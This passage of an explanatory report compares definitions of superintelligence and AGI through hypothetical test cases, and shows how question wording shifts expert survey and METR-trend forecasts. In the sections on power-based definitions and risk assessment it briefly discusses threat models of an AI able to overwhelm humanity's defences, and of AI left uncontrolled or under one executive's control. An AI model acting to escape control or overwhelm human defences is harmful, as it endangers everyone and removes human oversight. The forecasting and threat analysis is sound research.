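Similar differences underlie a dispute over whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes in superintelligence. Amodei has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One writer claimed that he probably does not believe in anything like the writer's idea of superintelligence, which implied that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large additional powers to steer the world, and that building it was practical. A commenter replied that a country of geniuses was obviously superintelligent,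 and that Amodei only expected it to solve problems more slowly than others expected. The writer conceded that the definition as written did not conclusively exclude Amodei's datacenter, but still thought his expectations were too modest.

Another commenter suggested that the two sides might disagree about how intelligent a system can become, how strongly the world resists rapid change, or whether powerful systems could agree to limit what they do. The commenter guessed that the main disagreement was about the world's resistance to change. If so, people could agree on how intelligent a system was and still disagree about whether to call it a superintelligence.

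*Keep the Future Human* (2023) considers both power and independence of action. It describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and warns that superintelligent systems could replace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. It compares these systems mainly with organisations and societies rather than individuals, because even a very clever person rarely has that kind of power.

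### Five test cases

Imaginary systems with unusual combinations of abilities show where these definitions disagree. The cases here are:

- AlphaGo, which plays Go better than the best people and does nothing else;
- an expert that far outperforms every human organisation at all existing tasks, but needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a new one;
- an untrained learner that could master any subject with a hundredth of the data and computation a person needs, but has not started yet;
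- a million copies of a system that works and learns as well as a typical professional in every field;
- an adviser that answers questions better than any group of experts, but has no goals and takes no action beyond answering.

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions. "Human obsolescence" is the alternative that Genewein and colleagues set aside.

| Definition | AlphaGo | Expert, slow to learn | Untrained learner | Million copies | Adviser without goals | Requires agency? |
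|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Yes, unless learning counts as an activity | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Bostrom | Only "domain-specific" | Yes | No | Possibly, as a collective | Yes | No |
| Morris and colleagues | No | No, if tests include learning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Only if they coordinate very well | Yes | No |
| "Human obsolescence" | No | Yes, if people cannot improve its results | No | Possibly | Yes, if people cannot improve its answers | No |
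| AAI-5 | No | Only if it keeps improving itself | No | Only if they surpass expert groups and keep improving | No | Yes |
| Maxwell | No | No | Yes | No | Depends on how it learns | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No | Yes, but with a low score | Yes | Only if they can learn to surpass people | Yes, if it can learn new tasks | No |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | No | Yes, if it can act and defences are weak enough | Not yet | Depends on coordination and defences | Not by itself | In practice |

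AlphaGo is the easiest case to classify, although Drexler would classify it differently. In his talk, he called its successor, AlphaZero, superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go. This fits his view that AI will surpass people in one area at a time, but it also means that superintelligence has existed for years.

The cases of the expert and the untrained learner separate competence from the ability to learn. Maxwell's definition excludes the expert and includes the learner. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition includes both, because it requires only that a system can eventually exceed people. But their measure, the speed of adaptation, would rank the untrained learner far above the expert.

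Morris and colleagues treat the expert differently again. One of their principles is to consider metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, as well as cognitive ones. A system that is worse than people at learning would therefore fall short of the top level. Another principle is to judge potential rather than deployment, which means that a finished system can count before anyone releases it. This principle does not cover what an algorithm might learn, so it does not qualify the untrained learner.

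The million copies are the hardest case, because it is unclear whether to judge each copy or the whole group. No copy is better than a good professional. As a group, they could meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, but he uses a different standard for groups. The group has to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system, including companies and scientific communities, across many very general fields. If it only had to vastly outperform individual people, present-day humanity would already be a superintelligence.

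We can estimate how much work Genewein and colleagues' bar requires. A group of 50,000 experts who each worked 2,000 hours a year would put in a billion hours over ten years. A million copies running continuously would put in 8.76 billion hours in a single year. That is more than enough hours, but the copies would have to divide the problem among 20 times as many workers and finish in a tenth of the time. If each step of the work depends on the one before, most of the copies will have nothing to do. The copies would also have to make up for having only the skill of typical professionals, since they are competing with experts.

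The history of science gives some reason to doubt that research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. Under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. This is weak evidence, since it is one commenter's own estimate from four lists of advances. The commenter thought the limit was how well the scientific community could recognise and spread new work, rather than how many clever people it had. Others thought the easier discoveries had run out, and one said that each new experiment on graphene had to be much harder than the last. Either explanation would mean that a million extra researchers would produce much less than a million times the results of one. If the problem is organisation, though, AI copies might suffer from it less, since they can share memories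 and need not compete for fame.

### Which definitions require an agent

The definitions from Good, Bostrom, and Morris and colleagues do not require a superintelligence to pursue goals. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, so a highly capable system can have little autonomy. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as their guide, but any output counts as an action under that score, so an adviser's answers would count too.

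Drexler's translator is a simpler version of the adviser. In his talk he described it as a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another, and he thought that any idea of advanced AI should allow for such a system. Most of the definitions in the table would exclude a translator with no other abilities because it is too narrow, not because it lacks goals.

Other definitions do include agency. AAI-5 describes an agent that keeps improving itself, and *Keep the Future Human* includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2021 version of Wikipedia's article opened by calling a superintelligence a hypothetical agent, then added that the word could also refer to problem-solving systems such as translators, whether or not their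 abilities belonged to agents acting in the world. People who had read only the opening sentence would find Maxwell's claim about learning and agency contradictory, because that sentence makes a superintelligence an agent by definition.

The power-based definition is less clear. An adviser with no goals could not overwhelm anybody alone, but a government or company that followed its advice might. The danger would then come from the adviser and its users together. One participant in the discussion of overwhelming superintelligence asked whether an AI that nobody controlled would be worse than one under the tight personal control of a company's chief executive. Anyone who looks only for goals inside the AI would miss the risk from the person controlling it.

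### What each definition is good for

Definitions based on learning are the most useful for theory. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are learning algorithms, and results about them concern how quickly a learner approaches the best possible performance. A theorist can study this without knowing exactly how close humans come to that performance. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues point out that because the Legg-Hutter score is continuous, they can study how systems might progress from AGI to ASI without a precise boundary for either.

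The levels defined by Morris and colleagues are the most practical for measurement, because testers can compare a system with skilled people one task at a time and report strengths and weaknesses separately. These comparisons can miss how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, so separate tests of adaptation would be useful. Genewein and colleagues' threshold cannot be tested directly, because it is impractical to assemble 50,000 experts for ten years and limit them to the technology of 2010. Testers could instead ask a system to reproduce a past achievement of a large research field, but its training data may already contain the answer.

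A law needs a test that regulators can apply before a system causes harm. This need became more pressing in 2025. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how the "Statement on Superintelligence" moved from the language of a pause to that of prohibition, and courts would have to know what a prohibition covered. A ban on overwhelming superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because the strongest evidence that a system could overwhelm humanity would come only after it had done so. Under Maxwell's definition, a dangerous model would be legal if its training had been inefficient enough. Performance tests are a better basis, but a law that applied only to systems superhuman at everything would be easy to evade, because a developer could leave out one harmless skill, such as judging poetry. A safer law would list the abilities that make a system dangerous.

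The same paper discusses Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", which the company describes as going far beyond human performance while remaining "in service of people". Including the intended purpose in the name may help a company explain its plans, but a regulator could not use the term to decide what to permit, because two copies of one model could have the same abilities and serve very different purposes.

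Risk assessors will find the power-based definition most useful, provided they measure defences as well as the AI. They also need to decide what counts as one system. A participant in the discussion of overwhelming superintelligence suggested counting copies together if they can coordinate. The most cautious estimate would compare all machine intelligence with only the part of human intelligence that people can apply to a common problem.

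## How the definition changes the forecast

Anyone who gives a date for superintelligence, or for the human-level AI that might precede it, has to define the term first. The best evidence on how much the definition matters comes from surveys that give comparable groups different wordings.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Some of them estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and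 more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks (1,714 answers) and in 2116 for occupations (774 answers). AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in who answered is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

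AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had already found a large gap, and its date for even odds on occupations was 122 years away.

| Answers collected | Even odds, tasks | Even odds, occupations | Gap in years |
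|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Eight years of AI progress, including the release of ChatGPT, moved the forecast date for tasks 19 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks still gives a date 56 years later.

The gap appears in the raw responses, so it does not come from the way AI Impacts combined the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, but a 2 per cent chance that they could do every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation of occupations should be at least as likely by any given year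 as full automation of tasks.

Random assignment shows that the questions caused the difference, but not which part of them did. As Grace and colleagues point out, only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version first asked people about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. AI Impacts could test the effect of the preliminary questions by giving them to only half of each group.

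The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent), while the other half gave a probability for each of several fixed numbers of years. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, respondents reached a 50 per cent probability at 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second.

These dates all combine many researchers' answers, and none is the answer of a typical researcher. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average crossed 50 per cent. Adamczewski instead took the median of the curves and gave the two wordings equal weight, which gives a 50 per cent chance by 2073, though no respondent was asked a combined question. He preferred to report a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an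 80 per cent chance by 2103. The range understates how much the experts disagreed, since a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1 per cent and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

People usually repeat the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The definition can also change as people repeat it. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

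### "All" and "nearly all"

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all". A 2018 survey suggests how many years this difference might add to a forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 per cent and would reach 60 per cent in ten years. The median respondent also expected an even chance of reaching 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50 years. The same people answered both questions, so the last nine percentage points account for half of the 50 years.

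A 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been accurate on shorter-term questions in earlier tournaments, allows a similar comparison. In a write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, Rose Hadshar reports participants' later answers to two questions about 2070. One defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The other defined transformative AI by its economic effect, a year in which world output was more than 15 per cent above its previous peak.

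| Median probability by 2070 | AGI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% |

Changing the definition from AGI to transformative AI divides the superforecasters' figure by 3.4 but the experts' by only 1.6. The experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters' for AGI and four times theirs for transformative AI. Because the effect of the definition depends on who is answering, we cannot correct for it by adding a standard number of years to a forecast.

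The same tournament produced a contradiction like the one in the AI Impacts surveys. One question was whether Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and superforecasters who also took the later survey gave this a median probability of 21 per cent. Yet the later survey's median for AGI was only 13 per cent, even though the deadline was 2070. Not everyone in the survey had answered the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Some forecasters may also have expected Bostrom to accept a lower standard than full substitution for human labour.

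### Who answers

Differences between groups of forecasters are usually smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations, but they can still be worth a decade or more. In the 2022 tournament, one question asked when a single system would:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who were trying to catch it out;
- answer questions competently across many fields;
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview;
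- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

The experts' median forecast was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Both groups used the same criteria, so the 14-year difference comes from the forecasters. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents did.

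Surveys also attract people with particular views. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examined the 170 people who had answered Müller and Bostrom. The largest group, 72 of them, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who choose that field may be inclined to think it will succeed soon. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did find that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two general conferences. The latest AI Impacts survey may instead be biased towards later dates. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and its organisers think that it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

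When both the definition and the forecasters change, we cannot separate their effects on the forecast. In October 2022, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Three months later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, gave a 31 per cent chance of AGI by the same year, defining it as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 per cent who could consult experts. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the two forecasts.

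A group's average forecast can also change because people join or leave the group, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out. The article follows individuals instead. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Individual changes are easier to interpret, provided each person keeps the same definition of AGI.

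### Questions open in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, so they gave their answers some thought. In spring 2026 the panel considered a demanding form of AGI, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median probability of 80 per cent that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

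People can easily omit the condition when they quote the date. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 given that it arrives this century, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40 per cent. The year by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive must therefore be later than 2050. The AI Impacts dates have no such condition, although the date for tasks is based on the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

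The panel's question also asks people to predict what other people will say. This makes the question possible to settle, but a forecaster who thinks AGI will exist by 2040 might still expect the panel to argue about it until 2045. Such questions are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misdescribed one of these questions.

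Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions that each define AGI by a list of tests. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school-leaving mathematics exam and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one requires a system that can pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions from many fields, solve programming problems and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In Metaculus's question list of July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

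According to Hadshar, the medians in October 2022 were 2028 and 2040. The gap between the two definitions has since shrunk from about twelve years to four. The median for the easier question has hardly moved in nearly four years, despite enormous progress in AI. One possible reason is that the question stays open until someone builds a single system that passes every test on a list and publishes the results, and AI companies have little reason to train their best models for one of those tests, a 1984 video game.

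The AI Futures Project, whose researchers also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier and describes one of these milestones, the Automated Coder. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This test depends on a choice the company will probably never have to make. The milestone also concerns only one occupation at one company, so a system could reach it long before meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

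| Question | What has to happen | Latest median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
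| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a harder list, including robotic assembly | October 2032 |

These dates come from different groups of people, so the table cannot show how much of the 70-year range comes from the definitions. The first two rows are an exception, because AI Impacts drew both groups from the same pool. Largely the same people answered the two Metaculus questions, though nobody assigned them at random.

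The institute's panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, 20 years before the same group's conditional median for AGI. The public's median for the software tasks was 2037, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Superforecasters had been more conservative than experts in 2022, so which group is more conservative depends on the question and the year.

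### Questions about superintelligence

Few surveys ask about superintelligence directly, and most of those that do ask about it as a follow-up to a question about human-level AI. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

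AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. The median answers in 2023 were 10 and 60 per cent. If the 60 per cent would hold whenever high-level machine intelligence arrived, then together with the 2047 date it implies a probability of at least 30 per cent by 2077. The answers have changed little since 2016, when they were 10 and 50 per cent, although the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved by many years.

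In a poll from October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI about both AGI and superintelligence. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. It defined superintelligence as a system that would considerably exceed the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent (about 23 people) thought that AGI already existed, and 5.9 per cent (about six) thought that superintelligence did. Another 43.7 per cent expected AGI within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that slightly more than half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, compared with 69.6 per cent for superintelligence.

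The sample is too small to support precise dates, but the comparison is useful because the same people answered each question. Most of those who consider today's systems AGI do not consider them superintelligent. The poll's definition of AGI is also much easier to meet than those in the other surveys. It requires a system to match one well-trained person across a wide range of tasks, whereas AI Impacts requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

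### A worked example

The effect of a threshold is easier to see in a trend than in a survey. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

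If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon).

Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives about four months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

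The first threshold below is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The second is the work of 10,000 experts for ten years, which comes to 200 million hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. The third is the work of 50,000 experts over the same period, which is close to Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
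|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 2 years |
| 200 million hours | 23.6 | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1 billion hours | 25.9 | 6.3 years | 8.6 years | 15.1 years |

At four months per doubling, raising the threshold from a month's work (167 hours) to the work of 10,000 experts (200 million hours) adds almost seven years to the forecast. Multiplying the number of experts by five adds only another nine months. The pace matters more for the demanding definitions. Slowing it to seven months per doubling delays the 167-hour threshold by ten months and the 200-million-hour threshold by nearly six years. Two people who agree about next year's AI could therefore disagree by many years about when superintelligence will arrive.

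The required level of reliability also affects the date. When the institute's panel gave its forecasts, the best horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Starting from 1.5 hours instead of 16 adds 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. The panel did not expect that pace to continue. Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months.

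The table shows how sensitive the result is to the definition and is not a forecast. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so even the starting point is uncertain. The larger problem is that team hours are not a task horizon. METR measures tasks that one skilled person can finish, and no one person could do a job that takes 200 million hours. Large teams divide their work, wait for experiments and lose time to coordination. An AI that could do a month of programming alone might be no closer to running a research field. Or thousands of copies of it might run one together long before its own horizon approached 200 million hours. The trend might also speed up if AI takes over AI research, or slow down if money and computing power run short. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty compounds so quickly under exponential growth that the median forecast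 may not be very informative.

### Why a learning-based definition has no comparable date

A forecast based on Maxwell's definition has to use a different trend, because the definition concerns how efficiently an algorithm learns, and a time horizon measures only what a finished model can do.

Published figures for algorithmic efficiency, which Genewein and colleagues define as the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, do not measure how much data a system needs to learn a skill. The data needed can rise while the computation needed falls. Since 2012, the computation needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet has fallen each year to about a third of its previous level, and studies of language models have found similar rates. A more recent estimate across many benchmarks is a sixfold improvement a year.

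The computation needed to train a neural network is roughly proportional to the number of its parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If a new method reaches the same score as the old one with a tenth of the parameters and three times the data, it uses 30 per cent as much computation. That counts as a more than threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the system needs three times as many examples.

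Forecasting the date would require a human baseline as well as a good trend in data efficiency. If AI needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a typical skill, and that ratio fell by a factor of three each year, AI would match people in about six years. If the ratio fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, it would take about 26 years. Nobody knows the right starting ratio, partly because it is hard to allow for what each has already learned. Maxwell's definition also covers every domain, so the domain where AI improved most slowly would determine the date.

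People do forecast particular feats of efficient learning. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimate when AI will beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and in 2023 they gave this at least even odds within ten years. Other examples are the 2022 tournament's 100-hour limit for Montezuma's Revenge and the count of actions in ARC-AGI-3. Questions like these have clear answers because they specify the skill and the amount of experience allowed. A general definition would need to do the same for a broad and representative sample of skills.

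### What a resolvable question must specify

The AI Impacts questions are useful for tracking opinion, but nobody could say with confidence that the events they describe had happened. In the survey, an individual task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could, if it chose, build a system to do it within a year, and no laboratory will build a machine for every task just to settle a forecast. A question that people can resolve needs observable results, a deadline and a judge. A question about superintelligence must also state which abilities count, whom the system must beat and by how much, what each side may use, and whether the system must work alone.

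One version of the question might be whether, by the end of 2031, an AI system will produce better work than teams of 20 experts on at least 90 of 100 unpublished research problems from 20 fields. Judges would compare the work without knowing which came from the system. Each team would have a year, while the system would have a month, $1 million of computing, and no human help after it gets the problem.

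The question covers only research ability, so a system that was superhuman only at persuasion or at running companies would not count. Fixing the list of fields in advance prevents arguments about whether a weakness in one of them matters. The system is compared with a team, which is harder to beat than the best individual and much easier to beat than an entire discipline.

The margin consists of the number of wins and the time allowed. A system exactly as good as the teams would win about 50 of the 100 problems, give or take five. Sixty wins would be reasonable evidence that it was better, but not that it "greatly exceeds" people in Bostrom's sense. The threshold of 90 wins is a choice, and forecasters should know about it before they give a date.

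Resources matter because a system that wins with $1 million of computing might lose with $1,000. The rules should also say whether the experts may use AI, or limit them to the technology available at a set date, as Genewein and colleagues do. A version based on learning would have to limit examples and practice as well as money, and use problems that could not have appeared in the training data.

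The question needs a separate rule for autonomy. The version above forbids human help, but it does not require the system to choose its own problems or pursue any aim after it delivers its answer, so a bounded service could pass. If the question also required the system to run a laboratory for a year, deciding what to study and how to spend the budget, the same model might fail, or might pass only after someone built a new scaffold around it. The forecast date would then depend partly on when a company chose to build such an agent and let it run.
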